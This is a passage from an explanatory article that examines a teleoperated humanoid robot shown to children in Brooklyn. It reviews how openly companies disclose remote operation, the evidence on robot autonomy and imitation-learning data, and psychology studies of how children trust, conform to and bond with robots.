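| Cuts the robot's internet connection | Carries on | Stops, unless the model runs on the robot | Carries on only if the voice uses another link |

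None of these checks is conclusive. A hidden person could type answers for a synthetic voice to read, and a fast language model may respond as quickly as a person. The company could settle the question with a log showing what the microphone recorded, what the model generated and whether anyone edited it.

The Futurist tried to answer questions in December, which suggests more strongly than the songs in Brooklyn that its speech generation was at least switched on. AFP does not report the questions or answers, so it is hard to say how well the feature worked.

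### Tesla's Optimus and 1X's NEO

The best-known case of poorly disclosed remote control came in October 2024, when Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks, chatted and played games with guests at a company event near Los Angeles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, introduced them without mentioning operators. Bloomberg reported within days that Tesla staff had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions. In one guest's video, a voice from a robot behind the bar said that a human was assisting it. Guests could find this out by asking, but people who only watched the broadcast could easily have thought AI controlled the whole performance.

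The Norwegian-American company 1X has been more open with buyers of NEO, its home humanoid. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that customers can pay $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month, and that human operators will steer the robot at first because it cannot yet work fully autonomously. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

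At a wage of $20 an hour, $499 a month would pay for about 25 hours of an operator's time, or less than an hour a day, even if 1X spent nothing on the robot. The business makes sense only if software soon takes over most of the work. A remote-controlled nanny would have the same problem, because the family would pay for a machine and still need a person to look after the child remotely.

Even when a company is open about its product, its videos can leave it unclear how much the robot does itself. In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, assembling Lego and picking grapes. Some of those actions were preprogrammed or under live remote control, according to a WIRED interview summarised in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026). The hands may still have done part of the work by themselves. Their sensors detect when a grape starts to slip, and the robot can then switch from pinching it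 to supporting it from below. A person might choose the grape while the robot adjusts its own grip, just as Rao might choose a direction while the robot controls its own legs.

Faraday Future's disclosure in Brooklyn compares fairly well with these cases. Rao held the handset in plain view, and the newspapers mentioned it. It is less clear whether anyone told visitors which parts of the performance he controlled or explained the voice to them.

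### What humanoids do unaided in 2026

Balance and walking are the most convincing parts of what the robot does itself. Humanoids' athletic performance has also improved a lot. One won a robots-only half-marathon in Beijing in a time faster than the human world record, according to a caption in Noovo Info. The caption does not mention who or what chose the route, and a robot could run that fast with a person steering it.

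The evidence on household work is more mixed. 钟 reports that a robot from the US company Figure washed dishes early in 2026 while controlled by an AI model, and considers 1X clearly behind Figure. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) judged in July that the hands of 1X's NEO were impressive but still needed reliable autonomy before they could handle everyday chores.

The SONIC experiments give actual success rates. The researchers connected their controller to a vision-language-action model, an AI model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They trained it on recordings of people operating the robot, then let it work with no human intervention:

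| Task | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 18 | 20 |
| Pick up a carrot | 15 | 20 |
| Pick up a scrub | 19 | 20 |
| Open a bin with its pedal | 7 | 10 |
| Throw a drink can into a pedal bin | 6 | 10 |
| Put a drill in a box and shelve the box | 7 | 10 |

This is real autonomy, and opening a pedal bin while balancing on one leg is difficult. The can task also shows how errors compound. It combines five skills, from walking to the table to throwing the can away. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed 59% of the time, close to the six in ten that the researchers observed. A job with twenty such steps would succeed about 12% of the time. Feeding a toddler and putting them to bed probably takes more than twenty steps, and is harder still because the toddler may move away partway through.

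At the June trade show, Hong Liu, who manages social media growth at Faraday Future, described a much easier process. According to Techlicious, Liu compared the company's downloadable skills to "an app store for the robots", where one owner can download clothes folding once somebody else has developed it. Sharing software this way is plausible, but the second owner's robot will have to handle different clothes in a different room. In NVIDIA's experiments, the robot failed about a quarter of the time on average, even after training on sets of 200 to 3,900 recorded attempts.

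Humanoids in 2026 can therefore do more alone than Rao's use of a handset might suggest. Some can also complete short household tasks they have been trained to do. But the ability to put an apple on a plate doesn't show that a robot would notice a child choking.

### Why a crowd may still need an operator

Given these limits, Faraday Future had good reason to have an engineer control the robot in the park. An operator can see a child running up from the side and recognise a frightened parent. Letting the 55-kilogram robot find its own way through a crowd of children would have tested its autonomy better, but it would have been much less safe.

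The operator is still an imperfect safeguard. People typically take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and SONIC takes another 0.16 seconds to blend an old movement into a new one. At one metre per second, a robot would travel about 40 centimetres in that time and would then still have to slow down. An emergency stop is also imperfect, because SONIC's stop mode makes the joints yield slowly instead of holding their position, so a standing robot would probably sink or topple. The operator therefore needs to keep the robot at a distance from children.

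The objection to having an operator is that it can mislead people about what the robot does itself. When the robot steps around a toddler, a visitor who hasn't noticed the handset may think that the robot saw the toddler and chose to be careful. A parent could then trust an unattended robot to make a judgement that Rao had made. A visitor who spots the handset may make the opposite mistake, dismissing the robot as a puppet and missing how much the balancing software does.

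Both mistakes are easy to correct by keeping the operator and labeling each function. Visitors could learn from a sign that a person chooses where the robot walks, that software keeps it upright, and whether its voice is recorded, generated or live. The demonstration would seem slightly less magical, but parents would know which babysitting skills the robot had actually shown.

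## What recordings made in a park could teach a robot

Faraday Future wants its customers' robots to supply training data. Its web page for business customers, *B2B Solutions · Embodied AI*, describes a loop in which the company's "data factories" improve its EAI Brain software, the better software makes the robots more capable, and more robots then generate more data. In practice, the company would sell robots, collect recordings wherever they work, train the shared software on those recordings, and send the improved version back to every robot.

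The company also hopes to earn money from the data. It describes its EAI Data Factory as combining "Web2 monetization with Web3 data assets". Web2 usually refers to ordinary internet platforms and Web3 to systems that record ownership on a blockchain, so the company seems to plan to sell data to other developers, possibly through a digital token. HR Tech Edge's *Faraday Future expands robotics push with largest ever EAI robot order* lists the types of data in the scheme: simulations, teleoperation, robots acting autonomously, and "embodiment-free" datasets, which probably means recordings of people working without a robot.

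A walk with Rao controlling the robot by handset would produce teleoperation data. Neither Sing Tao's article nor IBTimes UK's summary specifies what the developers recorded in Brooklyn, so outsiders can only work out how each possible recording would be useful.

### What the robot could have recorded

| Recording | What it could help train | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and balance readings | Walking on uneven ground | Stairs and cluttered floors |
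| Video, with the operator's steering commands | Moving through crowds | The operator's reasons |
| Sound, with the robot's replies | Conversation in noisy places | A judgement of which replies were good |
| Visitors' movements and expressions | Predicting who will approach or back away | People who kept their distance |
| Hand positions, with video | Gestures, and handling objects if the robot held any | The feel of an object, without touch sensors |

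The joint positions are probably less useful than one would expect from the amount of data. A whole-body controller most likely produced them, so a model that learned to copy them would mostly reproduce software the company already has. The positions could still help engineers correct a simulator, for instance if the robot's feet slipped more on real paving than on simulated paving.

Rao's steering commands are more valuable because they record choices that the controller did not make. Paired with video, they could train a vision-language-action model like the one in the SONIC experiments. Somebody would have to add instructions to the recordings, such as "walk to the railing without crowding anyone", but this is no longer a major obstacle. Xiaomi used an AI model to label more than 100,000 hours of recordings in roughly two weeks, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

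The same video could also train a world model, which predicts what will happen next if the robot takes a given action. Training compares the model's prediction with what the camera recorded next. A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of stepping forward and waiting before doing either. Recordings of a crowd are well suited to this training because they show how people move when a humanoid approaches them. But they cover only the actions Rao tried. If he never steered the robot straight at a child, the model's prediction of the child's reaction would be a guess.

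### Learning to copy an operator

Imitation learning trains a model on demonstration data, meaning recordings of what the robot sensed paired with what a person made it do. The simplest version minimises this quantity, called the loss:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*(*oᵢ*) − *aᵢ*)²

Here *oᵢ* is what the robot sensed at moment *i*, *aᵢ* is the operator's action then, *f* is the model and *N* is the number of recorded moments. The loss is the average squared difference between the model's action and the operator's. If Rao slowed the robot to 0.4 metres per second beside a pram and the model's output was 1.0, that moment would add 0.6², or 0.36, to the sum. Training adjusts the model until the average is small.

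If an operator passes half of all prams on the left and half on the right, a model that minimises the squared difference between its movements and the operator's will average the two and steer the robot into the pram. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a common remedy called flow matching. During training, the software blends the operator's movement *a* with random noise *ε* to get (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, with *t* between 0 and 1. The model learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the real movement. When the robot acts, the model starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in five steps. Different noise leads to different movements, so a well-trained model would steer the robot past the pram on one side or the other.

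Flow matching doesn't help with situations that are absent from the recordings, because the loss contains no term for them. This matters because the robot's own errors lead it into such situations. If it drifts slightly too close to a group of people, its camera view no longer resembles anything the operator saw, so its next choice is likely to be worse, and it drifts further.

A self-steering robot's mistakes can add up quickly. XR-2, the model that Xu and colleagues trained, plans new movements ten times a second, or 600 times a minute. As a rough calculation, suppose a robot steering itself at that rate got one decision in a thousand wrong. If it always recovered immediately, it would average less than one bad decision a minute. If it never recovered, it would have a 45% chance of going astray within the minute, and on average about 149 of its 600 decisions would be bad. Real robots fall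 between these two cases.

Careful steering makes the problem worse, because an operator who always stops two metres from a child records no example of what to do at half a metre. The more carefully Rao steered in Brooklyn, the less a robot would learn from his recordings about getting out of dangerous situations.

The usual solution is to let the robot act and have a person take over when it goes wrong. Researchers add the person's corrections to the training data and repeat the cycle. They call this DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works only when the robot makes its own decisions, so if Rao steered throughout, the outing produced no such corrections.

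### How much more data helps

Xu and colleagues tested both approaches on folding clothes, using a wheeled robot with two arms. Remote operators in virtual-reality equipment supplied the demonstrations. The robot failed 66% of the time with 30 hours of demonstrations and 16% of the time with 120 hours, so quadrupling the data cut failures to about a quarter. With 160 hours it failed 18% of the time, whereas continuing that trend would have brought failures down to about 12%. Xu and colleagues attribute the plateau to situations the robot reaches only when it acts alone.

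Three rounds of corrections then raised success from 58% to 74%, 82% and finally 93%. The starting version had learned ten sub-tasks at once, so this isn't a clean comparison with the 84% version. Still, 93% is better than any amount of ordinary demonstration data achieved.

Much larger collections help a model with many tasks at once. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, increased their training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, drawn from nine kinds of two-armed robot, and success rates kept improving with no sign of levelling off. For the main test, they gave the model 130 further demonstrations of each of 100 tabletop tasks, then tried it on four types of real robot with their bases locked in place. Even so, it completed only about 17% of attempts on average, compared with 13% for the best rival model.

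*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* gives an idea of how much data is too little. Its researchers trained a model with about five billion parameters on different fractions of a 20,000-hour collection. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the model's errors on unfamiliar recordings fell and then rose again during training, a sign that it had begun to memorise its examples. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, the errors kept falling.

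### Variety and mismatched data

Hours of recording are a crude measure of how useful training data is, because a thousand recordings of one kitchen are much less useful than the same number spread across different kitchens. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that performance in new settings improved steadily as the training data covered more places and objects. Adding demonstrations with the same places and objects produced no similarly clear pattern. For the simple job of arranging a computer mouse, the researchers predicted that a robot would need training data from 1,191 combinations of place and object to score near-perfectly with new mice in new places.

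*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tested variety separately from quantity by training 76 models on between one and 16 objects, with different numbers of demonstrations per object. Training on more objects consistently improved performance and reduced the number of demonstrations needed for each. In a rubbish-disposal task, halving the demonstrations noticeably affected performance with four objects but made almost no difference with 16.

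Mixing very different data can hurt performance, however, which matters for a company whose range includes both humanoids and four-legged robots. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), adding recordings from other robot bodies to standard public datasets reduced the success rate to 73.8%, and adding simulated recordings reduced it further, to 72.1%. In real-world tests, prior training on any of the mixtures still worked much better than no prior training.

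Training data from other robots and places was important to one model's success in unfamiliar homes, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey also describes ways to handle differences between robots' bodies, such as telling the model which robot each example came from. Faraday Future's plan to pool data from its different robots is therefore reasonable, but the benefit depends on this kind of engineering as well as on the size of the fleet.

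### One afternoon in Brooklyn

Suppose the robot spent two hours among visitors and recorded everything. The real duration is unknown, but two hours is a fairly generous guess for a promotional outing.

| Collection | Hours | Two-hour outings needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings of Xu and colleagues | 532 | 266 |
| Robot recordings of Wu and colleagues | about 20,000 | about 10,000 |
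| Hand-held gripper recordings in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | more than 100,000 | more than 50,000 |

At one outing a day, it would take 27 years to record as many hours as Wu and colleagues did. Even six hours of recording, the battery life Faraday Future claims, would equal only 0.03% of their collection. The outing also added little variety, because it covered only one park.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to small datasets, which can be very useful when they contain exactly the right task. In *FOMI* (2026), researchers taught a model tasks in which a robot has to press or push against things. The model had already trained on other robot data. People demonstrated each task with a hand-held device instead of a robot:

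| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| 25 | 42% |
| 50 | 59% |
| 100 | 78% |

Collecting 100 demonstrations took about an hour. When people operated the robot itself, 25 demonstrations were enough for a 70.5% success rate. Collecting those would take about half an hour at the reported pace.

Larger models can need even fewer examples. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), researchers gave models only five demonstrations of each task in a simulated test. The success rate rose from 39.4% to 77.4% when they replaced a two-billion-parameter model with a 552-billion-parameter one. A model that size needs data-centre hardware, so a robot nanny relying on it would have to stay connected to the internet.

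Two hours of recordings could therefore teach a robot something if they showed the task it was supposed to learn, which in Brooklyn was moving through a friendly crowd while someone steered it.

### From steering to childcare

A babysitter feeds, lifts and calms children, but Rao's steering commands contain no examples of feeding or lifting. More data of the same kind would not teach a robot to do either, because a model trained to predict those commands can output only what the handset could send, such as a speed, a direction or the start of a stored routine. The model might eventually replace Rao at the controls, but it could not direct the hand movements needed to hold a spoon.

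Singing comes closest to childcare, since a song can calm a child. But the reports describe no upset child in the park, and a recording of cheerful children watching a robot sing doesn't show how to respond when one starts to cry. Children who were frightened of the robot could also have stayed away, so the recordings might underrepresent the reactions a robot nanny most needs to recognise.

Parents probably gave the best examples of childcare in the park. If a father picked up a toddler who had fallen over, the robot's cameras could have filmed him. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025), training on everyday videos of people improved a robot's success at handling objects, including in unfamiliar tasks. But a video doesn't record how firmly the father held the child, and a robot would still have to translate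 his movements to its own arms. Filming families to train a robot would also require their consent.

Practising with a doll would be more direct. Going by the pace in *FOMI*, an operator could record 25 attempts at bringing a spoon to a doll's mouth in about half an hour, and those would probably teach the robot more about feeding than a summer of walks through the park. But a doll doesn't turn its head away or choke, so the robot would eventually have to learn from real children. The corrections that worked so well for folding clothes depend on letting the robot fail, which is unacceptable when failure could mean dropping a baby.

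Rare emergencies make the amount of data a problem again. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the failure rate in three robot tasks fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to a negative power (a power law). If that power were −0.5, for example, reducing failures tenfold would take a hundred times as much data. A robot that mishandled one feeding in ten could be an interesting research result but unusable as a nanny. Reducing that rate to one in ten thousand would take a million times as much data at the same power, if the trend held that far.

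### Crowds, timing and a larger fleet

Faraday Future can fairly reply that nobody expected one Sunday to be enough to train a robot nanny. The company plans to collect data from many robots in many places. Public outings also exercise skills a nanny needs, such as walking around people without knocking them over, noticing whether someone wants its attention and waiting for a child to finish a sentence. A robot can't learn that last skill from practising with a doll, and a public place offers a wide range of people to practise with.

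A small fleet could build up hours quickly. If each of the dozen full-size robots that Wang counted in Japan Today worked 20 hours a week and sent back everything it recorded, together they would produce about 12,500 hours a year. That would match the size of Wu and colleagues' collection in a little over a year and a half. Owners might not agree to share everything, though. A robot that spends its week at one reception desk would also add many hours but little variety, so it would be better to move the robots between trade shows, parks and shops. Even awkward encounters would be useful, since the survey describes methods for learning from failed attempts by giving the model a rating of each one.

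This makes the reply plausible for navigation and social timing. Faraday Future could test it by training two versions of the robot's steering software, identical except that one includes the recordings from public outings. Both would steer the robot, in random order, through a park that neither had trained on. An operator who doesn't know which version is running would take over only when necessary. The developers would mainly count takeovers per kilometre, but would also measure how close the robot came to children and how often people had to step out of its way. To test social timing, they could measure how long the robot takes to respond to a greeting and how often it interrupts someone.

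A small test would be enough. If the version without public recordings needed ten takeovers per kilometre and the version with them needed five, walking each version about five kilometres would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that takeovers occur independently. At one metre per second, that would take less than an hour and a half per version.

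## Experiments on how children respond to robots

Recordings from the park could show how children behaved around the robot, but not what they thought it was. Psychologists ask children that directly, and one of their experiments resembles the Brooklyn test, where Rao stood with a handset in plain view. In *The wizard and I*, Van Straten and colleagues (2022) had 168 children aged 7 to 10 each meet once with a Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot that researchers often use with children. A person operated the robot throughout, openly for some of the children and secretly for the others.

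The children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike. But they felt about as close to it and trusted it about as much as the other children did, and were no less inclined to see it as alive. If each group had 84 children, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Rao's handset probably helped children in Brooklyn understand who was steering, but it is less likely to have stopped any of them from growing fond of the robot.

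### What a remote control tells a child

Younger children also take a remote control into account, though less reliably. In *Remote control and children's understanding of robots* (Somanader, Saylor and Levin, 2011), 66 four- and five-year-olds watched Sparky, a metal robot on wheels, roll up to a ball and hit it. For half the children, an experimenter pressed a fake button before each move. In both groups, a second experimenter secretly drove Sparky from the next room, so only the apparent cause of the movement differed.

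A puppet then asked the children whether Sparky could see them, think, count to five, or remember them if they left. Children who had seen no buttons answered yes to 59% of these questions, and children who had seen them answered yes to 40%. The difference was clearest for seeing and remembering, which a child would count on a babysitter to do. Even 40% is high, given that a person was driving Sparky from another room. Only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds could say correctly whether Sparky had appeared to move by himself, about what guessing would produce, while 28 of the 32 five-year-olds could. Seeing a handset may therefore not have been enough for a four-year-old in the park to understand that a person was controlling the robot.

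Telling children what a robot lacks seems to affect their trust more than telling them who controls it. In a 2020 study of 144 children aged 8 and 9, van Straten and colleagues told some of them that a Nao robot has no human psychological capacities, such as emotions or self-consciousness. Those children trusted it less but felt just as close to it. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a study of 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot itself gave some of them this information and said it was a machine. Those children trusted it less and also felt less close to it.

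The three experiments differed in other ways, so comparing them is only suggestive. But if the pattern holds, having the Futurist say it is a machine without feelings would do more than Rao's handset to make children cautious. The line would be easy to add, but a company selling a companion may not want children to feel less close to it. Children would probably still form some attachment to a robot that said this. *The next best friend?* (2021), a doctoral thesis that includes three experiments of this kind, concluded that such openness changes children's relationships with a robot but does not prevent them.

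Knowing about an operator could even make a robot more appealing. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* found that people rated a robot as friendlier and more caring when they believed a person was controlling it, and suggests that they were judging that person rather than the robot. Something similar could explain why trust persisted in *The wizard and I*. A child in Brooklyn who trusted the robot may partly have been trusting Rao.

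### The Wizard-of-Oz method

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is acting on its own. The name comes from *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a curtain. The operator usually watches through a camera or a one-way mirror and picks the robot's next sentence from a menu or speaks it into a microphone.

MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends* is a researcher's account of secretly operating a robot in a Boston preschool in 2013. The researcher hid in a kitchenette with a laptop and a microphone while 17 children waited across the hall to talk to a small fluffy robot called Mox. Software raised the pitch of the researcher's voice before Mox's speakers played it. In *Getting acquainted*, the school had only one free room, so the operator sat behind the child, and the researchers introduced the operator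 as a student observer. None of the children paid the operator any attention. Evidently, an adult can control a robot from the same room without a child realizing it.

The method is especially common in research with children because speech recognition has worked less well for them than for adults, as Kory Westlund and Breazeal explain in *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*. The method doesn't always require deception. In *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction*, the researchers told the children beforehand that a person would operate the robot, then kept that person out of sight to avoid distracting them.

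Experiments with a hidden operator give good evidence of how children respond to a robot, but very poor evidence of what the robot can do on its own. Suppose a child tells the robot that her cat has died and it replies kindly. Her relief is real and measurable, but the operator heard what she said and chose the reply. A robot working alone might have carried on with the game. Much of the evidence that children bond with robots comes from sessions like this. A company can fairly cite it to show that children would like a robot nanny, but not to show that a robot could do a nanny's job.

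### Robovie and the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) used a hidden operator because they wanted behaviour that the robot could not then produce on its own. The 90 participants were 9, 12 or 15 years old. The sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, so the children had grown up without talking phones or chatbots.

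Robovie, a humanoid on wheels, spent about 15 minutes with each child. It showed the child an aquarium, chatted, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and sent Robovie to a closet. Robovie said that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was afraid of the dark. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

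| What the children said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I might go to Robovie for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |

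Almost all the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, 54% said the same of the robot Robovie, and none objected to putting a broom there. Only 14% called Robovie a living being, but another 38% would not say whether it was one. Children could care about Robovie's feelings and still think it was fine to sell it.

Before revealing the truth, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought somebody at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie. That was correct, but 81% of the children disagreed. Fifteen-year-olds were no better at spotting the operator than nine-year-olds.

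Every child saw the same performance, so the study can't separate the effect of Robovie's body from the effect of its script. A robot that says it is frightened encourages a child to think it has feelings. Developers who connect a humanoid to a language model now face the same choice about what the robot says, because they can instruct the model to talk about its feelings or to avoid the subject.

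The children's response to a mistake by Robovie matters more for babysitting than the closet does. During the visit, Robovie complimented the children on their shoes but called them orange when they were not. All of the children remembered the mistake afterwards, but 58% had not corrected it. More than a third of those children said they wanted to be polite or found the situation awkward. A child who is too polite to correct a robot about shoes may also say nothing when it mishears something important, such as which food the child is allergic to.

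### Children who follow a robot's wrong answers

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues tested whether children would go along with robots that gave visibly wrong answers. They used an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. The participant says which of three lines is as long as a fourth, after hearing the others at the table answer. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all give the same wrong answer.

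Vollmer and colleagues tested people alongside three Nao robots, called Snap, Crackle and Pop, that followed a script. Among 60 adults, those who sat with three people made more mistakes than those who answered alone, but those who sat with the robots did not. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a school in Plymouth, England, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots did worse, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong, so distraction alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

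In those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. The children had two wrong lines to choose from, so roughly half would have matched by chance. The published statistics imply about 64 wrong answers out of 264, so the children gave the robots' wrong answer about 18% of the time, partly by coincidence.

The experiment had no group of children sitting with human companions, so it can't show whether robots are more or less persuasive than other children. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in. That possibility would do little to reassure parents, because they would lend a robot nanny their own authority whenever they left a child with it.

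A newer experiment produced the same effect with one robot that could hold a conversation. Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, connected Naos to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and had them discuss mathematics in Swahili with 54 pupils in Tanzania, aged 12.7 on average. The robot introduced itself as a teacher to half the pupils and as a fellow learner to the rest. It helped with difficult exam problems, but it also asked four very easy questions and disputed the pupil's answer to each. For example, it argued that 6 ÷ 1 is 1 because there is only one person to divide the six into.

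Nearly all the pupils had answered similar questions perfectly in a written test. Even so, 13 of the 54, or 24%, gave up at least one correct answer for the robot's wrong one. In total, the pupils switched 26 of 216 answers, or 12%. Three pupils went along with the robot on all four questions. Those who switched said the robot had been right about the hard problems. One had noticed that it praised correct answers, and concluded that any answer it corrected must be wrong.

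Most pupils recognized that the arguments were bad, and many thought they were being tested. The researchers had also programmed the robot to argue for its errors, which a commercial tutor would not be designed to do. Models newer than GPT-4 make fewer mistakes in mathematics. But the pupils trusted the robot because of its record, so a better record could make them less likely to question the mistakes that remain.

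Much younger children also judge by past performance. The New Daily's *Little kids trust know-all robots more than incompetent humans* (2023) describes an experiment in which preschoolers preferred learning from a competent robot to learning from an incompetent person. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* similarly reports that children aged three to five trusted people and robots that had been accurate before. This is usually sensible, but a robot that is accurate about spelling may be wrong about whether a berry is safe to eat.

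Children distinguish between kinds of expertise when they have a choice. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project at the University of Michigan, 125 children aged 7 to 14 said whom they would rather ask about their health. They picked a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but a child alone with a robot nanny would not have that choice.

### Robots as tutors

Teaching is the part of Faraday Future's pitch with the most evidence behind it. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, combined 78 studies that compared people learning with a robot to a control group, with 4,819 participants of all ages. They measured the difference as Cohen's *d*:

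*d* = (average score with the robot − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores follow a bell curve, *d* also gives the position that an average learner from the robot group would have in the comparison group:

| The robot's role and the comparison | Average *d* | Position in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, compared with no training | 0.75 | 77th percentile |
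| Robot, compared with a tablet or other screen | 0.20 | 58th percentile |
| Robot and teacher together, compared with a human teacher | 0.88 | 81st percentile |
| Robot in place of the teacher, compared with a human teacher | −0.06 | 48th percentile |

The comparison with no training shows little about robots, because almost any lesson is better than none. The comparison with a screen is more useful to a family, since AFP reported that the Futurist would help with homework through ChatGPT, which also runs on a tablet. A gain of 0.20 is modest when the robot costs tens of thousands of dollars more than a tablet. The results also varied a lot between studies, and in some the robot's sociable behaviour may have distracted the learners.

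De Winter and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that robots work best as assistants and offer no benefit as replacements. A supporter of robot tutors could read the −0.06 as a sign that learners did about as well without a human teacher. With 27 comparisons, the average is precise enough to make a large disadvantage unlikely. But the tests measured what people remembered after training in subjects such as vocabulary. They did not measure other parts of a teacher's job, such as keeping order, answering unexpected questions and noticing when a child feels ill. Some studies also used a hidden operator, so a person could have helped the robot.

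The figure of 0.88 should also be treated with caution, because a robot and a teacher together give pupils more help than a teacher alone, and a second adult might do as much. Average effects were also about three times as large in studies from outside Europe (0.53) as in European ones (0.17). De Winter and colleagues had a language model rate how positively each paper described its robot, and the papers from outside Europe scored higher. Enthusiastic reporting may explain part of the difference in effects, although researchers whose robots worked well would also write more positively about them.

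The Tanzanian pupils' average score on hard exam problems rose from 1.13 to 2.86 out of 5 after a single session talking with the robot. However, Rutatola and colleagues had no group that practised without a robot, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone. They had also given the system the correct answer and the steps for each problem in advance. A robot helping with a child's homework would have to work these out itself.

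### Secrets and attachment

A hidden operator controlled Robovie when Kahn found that 57% of children would trust it with a secret, but a robot with a language model can now hold a conversation itself. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) reports interviews with people from communities that support children with a language disorder or experience of forced migration. The interviewees thought children might find it easier to tell a robot about something shameful, but warned that children come to trust robots quickly and could grow attached, especially if they have poor connections with adults.

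These opinions are based on experience, and no experiment in that study tested them. They are consistent with *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025. It found that children were more inclined to treat a chatbot as human when it had a humanlike persona and offered supportive companionship. Faraday Future's staff hope to give a humanoid robot both.

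Interviewees recommended telling children clearly what a robot is for and not introducing it as a human or a pet. A job title such as "nanny" or "companion" conflicts with that advice, because children already know that those words describe people.

### From a 58-centimetre robot to a 5-foot-8 one

At 5 feet 8 inches, the All-New Futurist is about three times as tall as a Nao. Children will probably still treat a robot of this size as a social being, because they have done so with robots of very different bodies, from a fluffy toy to a humanoid on wheels. For the same reason, showing children a remote control should have the same effect as it did with other robots. Tutoring results should apply fairly well to lessons that are mostly talk, as long as the child is comfortable enough to listen.

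The effect of a robot's size on conformity is harder to predict. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that adults may have resisted the Naos because they were small, and that an adult-sized robot might have more influence. Rutatola and colleagues also expect that size could matter. Their robot teacher stood slightly above the seated pupil's eye level, while the robot learner sat down, yet six pupils abandoned correct answers to follow the standing robot and seven to follow the sitting one. But a height difference of a few centimetres on a tabletop is a very weak test of size, and the two robots also behaved differently.

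The hugs are the result least likely to apply to a robot as tall as a parent. The experiments also don't show how many children would approach such a robot. Studies with young people have used adult-sized robots, including a 165-centimetre android in *A pilot study for robot appearance preferences among high-functioning individuals*. But that android closely resembled a real woman, a person was operating it, and the participants were autistic.

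A direct test would give a Nao and a Futurist the same voice and script, have each child meet one of them, and record how close the children came and how often they accepted a wrong answer. With about 50 children per robot, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one the fake buttons made with Sparky.

Another limitation is that the sessions were short. Robovie spent 15 minutes with each child, and the robot teacher in Tanzania averaged 19. De Winter and colleagues note that the motivation a new robot brings usually fades quickly, so a child might respond very differently on the tenth afternoon than on the first. Studies that followed robots in nurseries and homes for months are a better guide to how responses change over time. The short experiments are much more relevant to the Brooklyn Bridge Park visit, where the robot was also new to the children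 and stayed only briefly.

### Alone with the robot

Adults were also close by in these experiments, and their presence can change the results. Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2016) found in *Impact of robot responsiveness and adult involvement on children's social behaviours* that help from an adult could substantially influence how children behaved with a humanoid called Zeno. In Tanzania, teachers watched every session, and a child who is calm beside a robot with a teacher watching may not be calm once the teacher leaves.

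The Robovie study came closest to leaving a child in a robot's care. Partway through, the experimenter pretended to have forgotten a clipboard and left the room, leaving the child alone with Robovie for the first time. Robovie was awkwardly silent at first, and 83% of the children looked at it for at least three seconds. It then made conversation, which was its only other task. But four cameras were recording, and a person was still operating the robot.

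None of the experiments described here measured whether a robot could keep a child safe without an adult. Researchers could begin to test this by disconnecting the operator, having a trained carer watch through a one-way mirror, and counting how often the carer had to step in. They could also stage problems that put nobody at risk, such as a smoke alarm or an actor at the door.

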